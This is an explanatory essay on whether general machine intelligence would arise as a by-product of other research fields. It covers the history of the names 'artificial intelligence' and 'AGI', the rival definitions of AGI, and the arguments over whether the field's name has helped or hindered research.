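# Whether general machine intelligence would emerge as a by-product of other research fields

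## What the question asks

General machine intelligence is a machine's ability to learn and do most kinds of intellectual work that people can do. Some people expect it to emerge from work on something else, such as web search, translation, share trading or games, while others expect it only from people who set out to build it.

People still disagree about the name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). For now the new term covers exactly the systems that the old one covers in federal law. California's governor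 responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" (Infobae, *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?*, 2026). By December some federal agencies were still writing "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, described continuing uncertainty about what the new name means. The order changed only the label, which is the name under which people propose, fund and publish research, as distinct from what the research contains. Ten weeks is too short to show whether the new label has affected the work.

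The opening post of *ai origin question*, a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, lists ways general machine intelligence might arrive, including a better telephone assistant, a program that writes advertisements people will click on, one that plays the stock market, and one that sifts data for threats to national security. Someone replies that if we knew enough to make such programs generally intelligent by mistake, we would know enough to do it on purpose. The first poster then asks how anyone gained that knowledge, and whether nobody used it to make money before it was clearly sufficient. The two therefore disagree largely about timing. The accidental route requires a period in which the knowledge is already profitable but nobody yet recognises that it could produce general intelligence.

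### One task or most tasks

Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built, is the standard example of a machine with a single skill. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining between 100 and 200 million positions a second, using rules of thumb to choose which lines to examine more closely. Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, says that applying the insight and effort in Deep Blue to another task proved much harder. He also describes IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could handle questions on many subjects, but answering quiz questions was still one kind of work. When IBM then tried to make Watson into a physician, the result was a set of assistants for routine tasks.

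Human beings are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. Nobody is born able to design a skyscraper or work out special relativity, but people have learned to do both. An explanatory essay titled *general intelligence* treats this ability to learn as the defining feature: a general machine could learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". Such a machine might learn bookkeeping from manuals and old ledgers, then learn contract law the same way the following month. Today's leading language models, programs that assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word in a text, can do many tasks, but people disagree about whether they do enough to count as generally intelligent.

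### What AGI means

Since the 2000s, general machine intelligence as a research goal has usually been called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes how the name arose. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on military technology, which almost nobody noticed. Around 2001, a group of researchers planning a book about AI's original ambition wanted a new name for that goal, because they felt "artificial intelligence" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters. They rejected "Real AI" as a title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested putting the word "general" in the middle.

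The term soon lost its precise meaning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rival definitions by whether they concern what a machine can already do or what it can learn to do, and by which tasks count. These may be all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a standard of performance on paid work. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of tests for AI systems, instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which for them includes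 every environment a computer could in principle simulate.

A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether a machine matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, weight them equally, and test for them much as psychologists test people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new information in long-term memory. These scores do not establish whether GPT-5 was close to AGI by OpenAI's definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system's score does not directly predict how much work it will automate.

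Public claims have the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced "the AGI era" at the launch of a new model, and the head of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence would not settle such disputes, because "general intelligence" is a term of approval that rival parties apply in their own favour. Its best example is from 2023, when a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

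Goldfeder and colleagues argue, more radically, that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, plays badly by the standard of an ordinary modern chess program; we call him good because we compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. The argument matters less for the question of origins than it may seem, because the standard of "most kinds of intellectual work that people can do" compares machines with people and remains usable whether or not humans are general in some absolute sense.

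According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and machines will probably combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. If that is right, general machine intelligence need not have a single origin. Its parts could be developed years apart and for different purposes, such as research or advertising.

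### Three senses of "by-product"

People who say that general intelligence will be a by-product can mean any of three things.

A capability is a by-product in aim if it comes from people who were not trying to produce it. For example, commuters who cut across a field to catch a train wear a path into the grass without meaning to.

A by-product in ingredients is something people build on purpose, using methods or hardware that others made for other purposes. An example is a go-kart that a child builds with the wheels from an old pram.

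A by-product of training is a skill that a learner acquires without being trained for it. For example, an office junior who copies out business letters for a year will probably learn to write one.

A capability is a by-product in ingredients only if someone set out to build it using things made for other purposes, so by definition it cannot also be a by-product in aim. Either kind can also be a by-product of training. For example, a company whose stated goal is general machine intelligence might train a program on text from the web and find that it has learned arithmetic nobody taught it. The arithmetic is a by-product of training. The system as a whole is a by-product in ingredients, because people wrote the web pages for other purposes, but it is not a by-product in aim. If an advertising firm's copywriting program unexpectedly became competent at accounting and law, those abilities would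 be by-products both of training and in aim.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing where the ingredients of general intelligence come from with whether anyone is trying to build it. Shadbolt writes that without the data of the web the last two decades of progress in AI "would have been inconceivable", and he gives a large share of the credit to the electrical and materials engineers who made computers faster. A reader could take this as proof that general intelligence comes from other fields. Another could answer that OpenAI wrote its goal into its charter. Both would be right, since the first is talking about ingredients and the second about aim.

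It is also hard for an outsider to infer researchers' aims from their work. For decades researchers wrote programs that stacked toy blocks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, says that stacking blocks was nobody's ultimate aim; they chose problems on which their tools allowed progress, and hoped that the results would matter for human-level intelligence. He counts at least twenty or thirty groups that split off from AI under their own names, and maintains that all AI researchers were ultimately after general intelligence. This is one insider's testimony and probably too sweeping, but even if only some of them were, a narrow result with an unrelated name may have come from someone pursuing that goal.

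### The AI effect

Past by-products are also difficult to count because what people call artificial intelligence (AI) keeps changing. The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a capability AI once machines have it. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of speech recognition, which many people once thought of as AI but now see as a telephone feature. He also quotes a folk definition among researchers, that AI is "a computer doing what we used to think only a human could do". On that definition, a capability gradually stops counting as AI as people get used to machines having it.

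Hawley shows that techniques from outside AI can also be relabelled as AI. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries without thinking they were building minds. Much of machine learning is closely related to curve fitting. Since machine learning now counts as AI, old statistical techniques are now called AI too, often because the name attracts attention.

Suppose a historian lists AI's capabilities and counts how many came from outside the field. The list may omit speech recognition or credit it to the telephone industry, although AI researchers worked on it for decades. It will include curve fitting as a contribution from statistics, although nobody at the time regarded it as a step towards machine intelligence. Both mistakes make by-products look more common than they were. But the list will also omit any clever system that came from another field and was never called AI, which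 makes by-products look rarer. I see no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. It is safer to describe each capability by its task, and then look for what its makers said at the time about their purpose.

The meaning of "AGI" shifts in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria change as machines master tasks that people had thought required human intellect. If a trading program became generally intelligent, its owners might for some time call it very good trading software.

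### Two disputes, four positions

The dispute over the name "artificial intelligence" is about how the term affects people who hear it, and it is independent of the dispute over which kind of work will lead to general intelligence. Proof that the name frightens grant committees would not show whether general intelligence will come from a laboratory or a trading desk. If general intelligence emerged by accident at a trading desk, that would not show that the name had ever harmed anyone.

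| | General intelligence comes from people who set out to build it | General intelligence comes from work on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The label does harm** | Keep the goal and pursue it under another name | Drop the name, and fund search, translation or trading for their own sake |
| **The label does no harm** | State the goal openly and fund it as such | Leave the name alone, and look for results in other fields |

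People seldom fit a box exactly. Goldfeder and colleagues come near the top left because they want to replace "AGI" with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" and predict that this would give the field clearer goals and faster progress. But their proposal also changes the goal, since they want machines that specialise, and they support their prediction with argument rather than a measured effect of renaming. Legg and the others who settled on "AGI" also belong at the top left, though only mildly, because they found the old name too loose to mark the field's original goal and kept that goal under a new name. A LessWrong commenter who uses the term without complaint and thinks AGI will most plausibly come from someone trying to create it belongs at the bottom left. The opening poster on LessWrong fits the bottom right, being content to use the term but remarking that the people then trying to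 build AGI "seem like kooks".

Brooks shows that the choice of label also matters. He accepts the term "artificial intelligence" but objects to "AGI", because it persuades journalists that work towards human-level machines has only just begun. By his count, thousands of researchers had already been doing that work for 62 years.

Chollet has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because funding poured into language models at the expense of other approaches, as Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He is criticising the route that a deliberate effort took, and he could make the same criticism whatever the field was called, although complaints about funding are easily mistaken for complaints about a field's name.

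The two disputes can still affect each other. If a bad name drives researchers to work under other headings, their results will later look like by-products of those fields, even though the researchers never gave up their original aim.

The answer affects where research money should go. It also affects whether the people watching when such a system appears would have been looking for general intelligence or just trying to get more clicks on their advertisements.

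## How the field got its name, and the case that naming the goal helped

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, named a planned summer project the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, and "artificial intelligence" later became the name of the whole field. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, signed the proposal with him. Mitchell recounts in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that they wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, which amounted to general machine intelligence, though they didn't call it that.

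McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, explained why he chose the phrase "artificial intelligence". A few years earlier, he and Shannon had begun collecting papers for a book. Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't mention intelligent machines, so that they would not seem arrogant, and they settled on *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he named the summer project, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" and commit openly to the goal.

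Twenty years later, McCarthy was more casual about the name. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he says he had to call the project something. He also admits he had no right to complain about the book, because Stephen Kleene's contribution became the most famous early paper on automata. In between, he had given another reason for the name, which was to escape association with cybernetics, a rival field.

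These accounts are compatible, but all date from more than thirty years after the event. McCarthy warned in 1987 that he had not looked at documents or interviewed anyone, and that the job needed a historian. Kline (2011) used unpublished archives in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* and described the relations between the three fields as complex. The proposal reveals little about McCarthy's motives because, as Brooks points out, it introduces the phrase without fanfare and never defines it.

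### What the other names would have meant

Cybernetics was the best established alternative. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, its leading figure, and his colleagues studied control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Their central idea was feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, describe a movement whose members hoped to rise above the separate disciplines and whose meetings between 1946 and 1953 included sociologists and anthropologists. Researchers who worked under this name would have taken on an interest in everything that regulates itself, and thinking is only a small part of that.

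In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), McCarthy says that the cyberneticians' concentration on analog feedback, which uses continuously varying quantities such as a voltage, seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a "guru" or arguing with him. There was a technical disagreement behind this. McCarthy recalled that Wiener and several other early theorists thought in terms of building machines, not programming computers. Alan Turing had argued for programming in 1950, and a few researchers had written programs by the time of the Dartmouth project.

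The name "automata studies" would have pointed researchers towards mathematics. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs. A turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. At Princeton, McCarthy had told the mathematician John von Neumann about an idea for representing a brain and its environment as automata, and von Neumann urged him to write it up. McCarthy never did, because he concluded that the structure of such a machine was the wrong place to represent what a brain knows. This was probably part of his objection to the name, along with a few dull papers.

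Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, called their subject "complex information processing". This was the least ambitious of the names, since a payroll program also processes information. Their other phrase, "simulation of cognitive processes", was more specific and would have tied the field to psychology. A program that proved theorems by a method no person would use could succeed as artificial intelligence, but it would fail as a simulation of human thought.

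McCarthy wanted the second standard. His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) defined artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how humans or animals realise them. In the 2007 interview he objected even to the word "imitate". He cared about the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

The name he chose therefore committed researchers to a goal while leaving the method open. It also gave them a reason to study problems that no customer needed solved. A researcher with a grant for artificial intelligence can spend a year on how a machine might form a concept, without having to produce translations as a translation grant would require.

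### McCarthy's argument for the name

McCarthy conceded in 1987 that the 1956 Dartmouth project had produced little science, but he thought it important because it gave the subject a name and drew engineers' attention to it at a professional meeting that September. In the spring of 1958 he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. Newell and Simon kept their own term for some years, but people eventually accepted that the field's name should express its long-term goal. McCarthy added that the organisations that took longest to accept this "also didn't contribute much to the subject".

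Any effect the name had in turning people towards the goal came after that summer. The organisers had requested $15,000 as McCarthy remembers it, or $14,000 according to Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, and the Rockefeller Foundation granted only half. By the time the grant came through in December, most of the invited scientists had made other plans. Some never came, and almost all the rest stayed only for short periods. McCarthy says that those who already worked on intelligent machines mostly continued with their previous approaches, and that those who mainly worked on other problems did not start working on intelligent machines.

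The summer did have some later effects. Minsky suggested that a program for proving theorems in geometry should use a diagram as a guide and try to prove only statements that were true in the diagram. Rochester liked the idea and put Herbert Gelernter, who had just finished a doctorate in physics, to work on it at IBM. Gelernter had a working program by 1959. So the project brought at least one newcomer into the field, but it did so through a specific technical idea that would have been just as attractive under another name.

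Within a few years, McCarthy asked scientists for work on roughly the same subject under two names, one modest and one bold. The modestly named book, *Automata Studies*, drew one or two papers on intelligent machines, several on automata and one classic. The Dartmouth project, which had the bolder name, drew short visits and produced no report. A book and a summer meeting are too different for the comparison to prove anything, but it is hardly evidence that the bolder name worked better.

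McCarthy later told the story of the MIT laboratory differently. In the Computer History Museum's record of it, he and Minsky had just decided they wanted a project when Wiesner came down the hall. They asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch, a machine for preparing punched cards. Wiesner offered them six graduate students as well, because he had promised to support six mathematics students from a large military contract and did not know what to do with them. A project with almost any name would have solved his problem, though he may well have liked the sound of artificial intelligence. Not all of the students took up artificial intelligence, either. One wrote a chess program that looked for checkmate in three moves and a couple worked on a compiler, but they wrote their theses in pure mathematical logic.

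In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy attributes the much larger sums that followed in the 1960s to the creation of ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, and not to the field's name. ARPA had new money just as his colleagues were ready to ask for it. He also credits the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the relevant basic science. McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly in America if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers. He evidently did not expect the name to impress scientists who were not already sympathetic.

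### The groups that used other names

McCarthy's remark about the hold-outs is hard to reconcile with Newell and Simon's work. According to Carnegie Mellon University (formerly the Carnegie Institute), by December 1955 they had written a program that proved theorems from a classic work of mathematics. They presented it at Dartmouth, and Holme and Tsvetkova note that some people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. By McCarthy's account, the only people who came with results from a computer were Newell, Simon, their colleague Cliff Shaw and IBM's Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, while he and Minsky "had theories". McCarthy also took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw and used it to develop Lisp, a programming language he began in 1958.

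They did use McCarthy's term in March 1956, when they added four pages to the Dartmouth proposal and, as Brooks reports, placed a large part of their work under the heading of artificial intelligence. Two months later they issued a RAND report called "Current Developments in Complex Information Processing", which is listed in the bibliography *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*. They seem to have used McCarthy's term for his meeting and their own elsewhere. Their example shows that a group could do the best work of the period without putting the goal in its title, but the name may still have helped people who had fewer results to show.

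McCarthy could reply that Newell and Simon eventually came round and that he had more stubborn organisations in mind, but he named none. IBM is a plausible candidate, since he says it turned against artificial intelligence in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983. But during those years IBM's speech-recognition group developed statistical methods that the rest of the field later adopted.

Even if the pattern were real, the name may not have caused it. An organisation with no interest in intelligent machines would avoid the term and contribute little in any case. The claim is also partly circular, because someone who counts contributions to "artificial intelligence" will tend to miss work done under other names, which by definition includes the hold-outs' work.

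Simon eventually gave up the argument about names, though grudgingly. Simon (1996), in a footnote to *The Sciences of the Artificial*, says that his group had preferred its own phrases and that he thought "artificial intelligence" was coined at MIT, which is wrong. The remark may be much older than the 1996 edition, because the chapter comes from lectures he gave in 1968 and revised only lightly. He disliked the word "artificial", for which his dictionary offered synonyms such as "sham" and "spurious", and President Trump has since made the similar complaint that it makes the technology sound fake.

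But Simon found that his own vocabulary had the same defect, since the dictionary definition of "simulate" was to have the appearance of something without the reality. He concluded that "artificial intelligence" seemed to be here to stay and that it might prove "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He expected that people would in time hear it as an ordinary idiom and that critics would stop using it to make easy rhetorical points.

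Simon's concession is about the difficulty of changing a name that everyone already uses. He does not say, as McCarthy did, that the name helped people keep the goal in view. Carnegie Mellon now credits Simon and Newell with having "invented artificial intelligence", using the name they had avoided.

### AGI as a second banner

The name "artificial intelligence" does not seem to have held researchers to the field's original goal, since by the 1980s at least one ambitious student thought that goal needed another name. Ben Goertzel, who later did most to spread the term "artificial general intelligence", was interested in what he privately called "real AI". He told MIRI, an institute concerned with the safety of advanced AI, that this had little to do with what usually preoccupied academic and industrial researchers. He took a doctorate in mathematics instead, partly to avoid the narrow programs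 then popular in computer science departments.

People often ask Goertzel whether he invented the term, and in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) he answers "not quite". Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested it as the title of a 2005 book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited. Goertzel learned only afterwards that Gubrud had used the term earlier. Legg therefore coined it independently, and Goertzel brought it into wider use.

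Goertzel thought "real AI" was too provocative, since a narrow program is real too. He also passed over "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of a chess machine as strong as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" to mean something else, the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" kept the connection with a familiar term and recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel was not especially fond of it, and pointed out that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence means.

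He told MIRI that a main aim of the new label was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his own projects, although he also wanted to encourage such work more widely. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to help him raise funds. Klein had little luck with investors. The two then decided to raise the profile of the goal first, hoping that money would follow.

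They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free because they wanted the right people to come, and they covered the expenses themselves, with Klein paying most of them. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. Goertzel wrote to individual researchers whose work seemed relevant and asked them for papers. He later found that people who would never have submitted a paper on AGI might still accept an invitation to give a keynote, and that some of them stayed involved.

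At the workshop he also learned how many AI researchers had been pursuing general intelligence in secret because they feared for their reputations. This is probably the best evidence for McCarthy's view, since people who had hidden their goal began to discuss it once it had a respectable name and a meeting. But it also counts against his view, because these researchers already belonged to the field McCarthy had named to keep that goal in plain sight, and fifty years later some of them were embarrassed to mention it to their peers.

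The secrecy also limits how much credit the new label deserves. Goertzel described the surge of interest as "waiting to happen" and doubted that anyone could build a new field so easily without such a hidden community. On his account, the label helped existing enthusiasts find one another. There is less reason to think it gave many people a new ambition.

Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to a particular approach. Brooks, however, saw groups with very little in common, either in their approach or in how they measured progress. By his count in 2018, the field's journal had published 47 papers in ten years and its conference attracted about twenty a year. He said none of them described a system that displayed intelligence in any meaningful way. By comparison, a computer vision journal he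 had helped found in 1987 had published 2,080 articles.

These figures are a good reason not to mistake a new name for a new research effort. They are less useful for measuring the label's influence, because a researcher who took up the goal after a conference might publish the results anywhere. Goertzel's own claims are about collaborations and legitimacy. For example, he mentions an article on AGI in *AI Magazine*, a mainstream periodical of the field, with co-authors from IBM and other large firms. He accepts that nobody can know how AI would have developed without his efforts, but he believes they had a serious effect.

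The evidence that the name helped with funding is weaker. Goertzel told MIRI how he and Klein hoped to raise money, but he did not name any sum that the new term or the meetings had brought in. Large investments in AGI came later and went to companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, whose investors were backing particular people and plans as well as a name.

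## The case that the name "artificial intelligence" slows the work

McCarthy wanted a name that would commit researchers openly to their goal. In remarks quoted by Willison (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang recalled a Twitter exchange in which someone asked what artificial intelligence is and someone else answered, "A poor choice of words in 1954". The joke's date is off by a year, but Chiang agreed with its point and thought a different phrase might have avoided much of today's confusion. That confusion slows research only if it changes what people do, for instance by leading a programmer to stop too early or a committee to withdraw a grant.

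### Wishful names

The AI researcher Drew McDermott found the problem inside individual programs. Programmers choose names for the parts of their programs, and these names do not affect what the computer does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues used "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL that described what they hoped a routine would do.

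Suppose a researcher writes a program that answers questions about short stories and gives the name UNDERSTAND to its main loop, the part that repeats until the job is finished. Anyone reading the code will see a story go into UNDERSTAND and an answer come out, and may conclude that the program understood the story. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's suggestion that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 performs some part of understanding. The program would run as before, but the researcher would now need evidence, such as correct answers to questions that the story does not answer directly.

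One of McDermott's examples came from Newell and Simon, who had avoided a grand name for their field but called one of their programs the General Problem Solver. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page, McDermott thought the name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction" over a program that solved puzzles. He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes the method. The program compared its current position with the goal and used particular differences between them to choose the next step.

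Another habit that McDermott mocked shows how overclaiming could delay research. A researcher finds the faults in the first version of a program, then behaves as if identifying them were the same as writing the second version. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of McDermott's paper, Ireson-Paine says that this inhibits further research. Few people want to spend years building something they think already exists. A wishful name could have the same effect. A student looking for a thesis topic might well avoid story understanding after hearing that another laboratory's program already does it.

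Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. Mitchell says that benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation tested only limited versions of the skills in their names, and that many let machines succeed by exploiting statistical shortcuts, much as a pupil might pass a multiple-choice exam by noticing that the longest answer is usually right. When machines overtook the human scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline announced that Microsoft's model had outperformed people in "natural-language understanding".

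The headlines are fairly good evidence that names mislead journalists. Mitchell also thinks human terms can unconsciously affect how experts see their own systems, and she quotes the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program describing when the program "thought it would win". This is weaker evidence, because he might have known exactly what he meant, and the remark does not show that anyone chose a worse experiment as a result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Mitchell's concern but accepts that such terms can be useful shorthand when people make their scope explicit. McDermott himself expected other fields to turn out to have equally bad faults.

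It is also unclear how far McDermott's argument applies to the name of a whole field. "Cancer research" states an aim without claiming that researchers have cured cancer, and McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in the same way. But people now also use the phrase for the product. McDermott's objection applies much better to a company that says it sells artificial intelligence than to the field, because the company is claiming a result.

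### The wrong target

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, is more worried about what the name leads people to work on. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he calls the field's original project "human-imitative AI". In an excerpt that Digital Scholarship published, he asks whether this project is the best or only way to approach some larger problems, by which he means engineering large systems in which computers and people together draw conclusions from data and act on them.

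His main example was an ultrasound scan from his wife's pregnancy, which showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told them the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now one in twenty. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier on a machine with lower resolution. He concluded that the newer machine was probably showing spots the older one would have missed, and that many of these were noise. The geneticist then recalled that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. Jordan thought other parents had probably been getting the same bad advice, and that the remedy was a medical system that tracked where its data came from and when they still applied.

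He argues that nobody would have developed chemical engineering by first trying to build an artificial chemist and then asking it to design the factories. Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us* reproduces a passage in which he says that the prospect of a machine that rivals us is entertaining, but "unfortunately, it distracts us" from making computers and people work well together.

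Jordan also said that human-imitative AI had so far achieved only limited success. That was reasonable when he wrote it in the late 2010s, but it is much less convincing now. His argument about engineering has held up better, because a program that read ultrasound scans as well as any doctor would still have frightened the Jordans if it had relied on the old study.

The claim that AI crowds out this work is harder to assess. Jordan gives good examples of neglected problems, but he does not measure how many people or how much money AI drew away from them. McCarthy also did not intend the goal that Jordan criticizes, since McCarthy objected even to the word "imitate". Even if Jordan is right, the harm is to medicine, transport and other fields that need better systems, and general machine intelligence might arrive sooner because the name drew talented people away from those fields.

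Other writers share some of Jordan's dissatisfaction but would choose a different target. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, supports his call for systems that "work as claimed". But she also takes his article to show that many people have lost sight of the full richness of human intelligence, which gives little reason to study it less. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the field's focus on the individual mind. It considers it plausible that a focus on the intelligence of groups would have produced very different systems, though it concedes that these are hard to envision.

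### Expectations that results cannot meet

Jerry Kaplan, who taught at Stanford and wrote a popular book on AI, blames the name for public fear. In *AI's PR Problem*, Kaplan (2017) says a "less spooky" name, such as "anthropic computing", might have made the subject seem as prosaic as operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. He also thinks the field lacks a coherent theory that outsiders could use to judge its progress, so the loudest voices get the most attention.

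Kaplan does not claim that fear has slowed research. He mentions a campaign against autonomous weapons and a European Parliament committee that wanted to register intelligent robots, but people could support both efforts whatever the field was called. His substitute name isn't obviously safer, because "anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, feared in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) that poor descriptions of neural networks' success would misguide young researchers and misallocate money. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings. Darwiche compared this to chemistry students drawing a curve through their measurements. The curve can predict the next measurement without explaining the chemistry.

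Darwiche gives the example of a balloon that lifts a lever as someone blows air into it. After enough trials, a program can learn to predict the lever's height from the amount of air. But it has not learned how the apparatus works, so it cannot predict what will happen if someone pinches the balloon. That requires a model, by which he means a representation of the mechanism.

Darwiche thought people were calling neural networks "human-level" partly because they had relaxed the standard of success. Early translation programs were for intelligence agencies, and a mistranslation could have caused a political crisis. By 2017 most people used translation programs to get the gist of a web page, and they were happy with anything better than nothing. Such programs are useful, but Darwiche thought it would be a mistake to fund research as if the original problem had been solved.

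Darwiche had seen something similar before. In the 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from interviews with specialists, and claimed that some of them outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Stanford set up a separate master's degree in which students spent the second year building one. Darwiche was in its last class, and he remembers hearing that ordinary computer science could harm the thinking that such work required. Later, when methods based on probability succeeded, universities almost stopped teaching AI students symbolic logic, which he says researchers then needed to extend those methods. He calls this being "bullied by success". A young computer vision researcher told him that a paper without a neural network could no longer get into a top conference.

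These are one researcher's recollections, but they describe a plausible way to lose time. They have little to do with the field's name, though. Darwiche objects to how people describe particular results, and the name he would like to change is that of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which he would call "learning approximations of cognitive functions". Events since 2017 have weakened his case, because the concentration on neural networks produced language models that now do much of what he doubted such systems could do. He had asked whether they could read a paragraph of school science and answer questions about it, and eight years later GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Nobody can know, however, what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

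Darwiche also now believes that disappointment can be useful, because crises make researchers think harder. He began his career during the slump of the late 1980s, when the field could not manage simple tasks that people do every day, and he credits that crisis with Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities.

The name is not clearly to blame for the field's failed predictions either, since people seem to have overpromised under other names too. Mitchell quotes Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, made when Simon still preferred to call his field complex information processing. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine called the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. That forecast did not depend on the words "artificial intelligence".

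Conversation with a program can also lead people to see a mind in it, even when its maker has claimed nothing of the sort. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's words into questions. Rehak recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) that Weizenbaum meant to show how easy it was to simulate understanding, and was astonished when people, including professionals, credited the program with empathy.

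This is close to the reason the software developer Simon Willison gives for keeping the name. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) says that language models at first resemble the talking computers of science fiction, and that people discover the faults only as they use them. He agrees that trusting such a system with decisions that affect people's lives is dangerous, but he doubts that refusing to say "AI" helps. He had tried writing "large language models" instead and had to explain the term every time.

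Two days later, Willison (2024) apologised for the post's tone in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that there are many good arguments against the name and says that using it is a personal decision. He would still rather spend his time explaining how the systems work than persuading people to call them something else. His evidence is mostly his own experience, but the critics have not produced a case in which a new name corrected the public's expectations.

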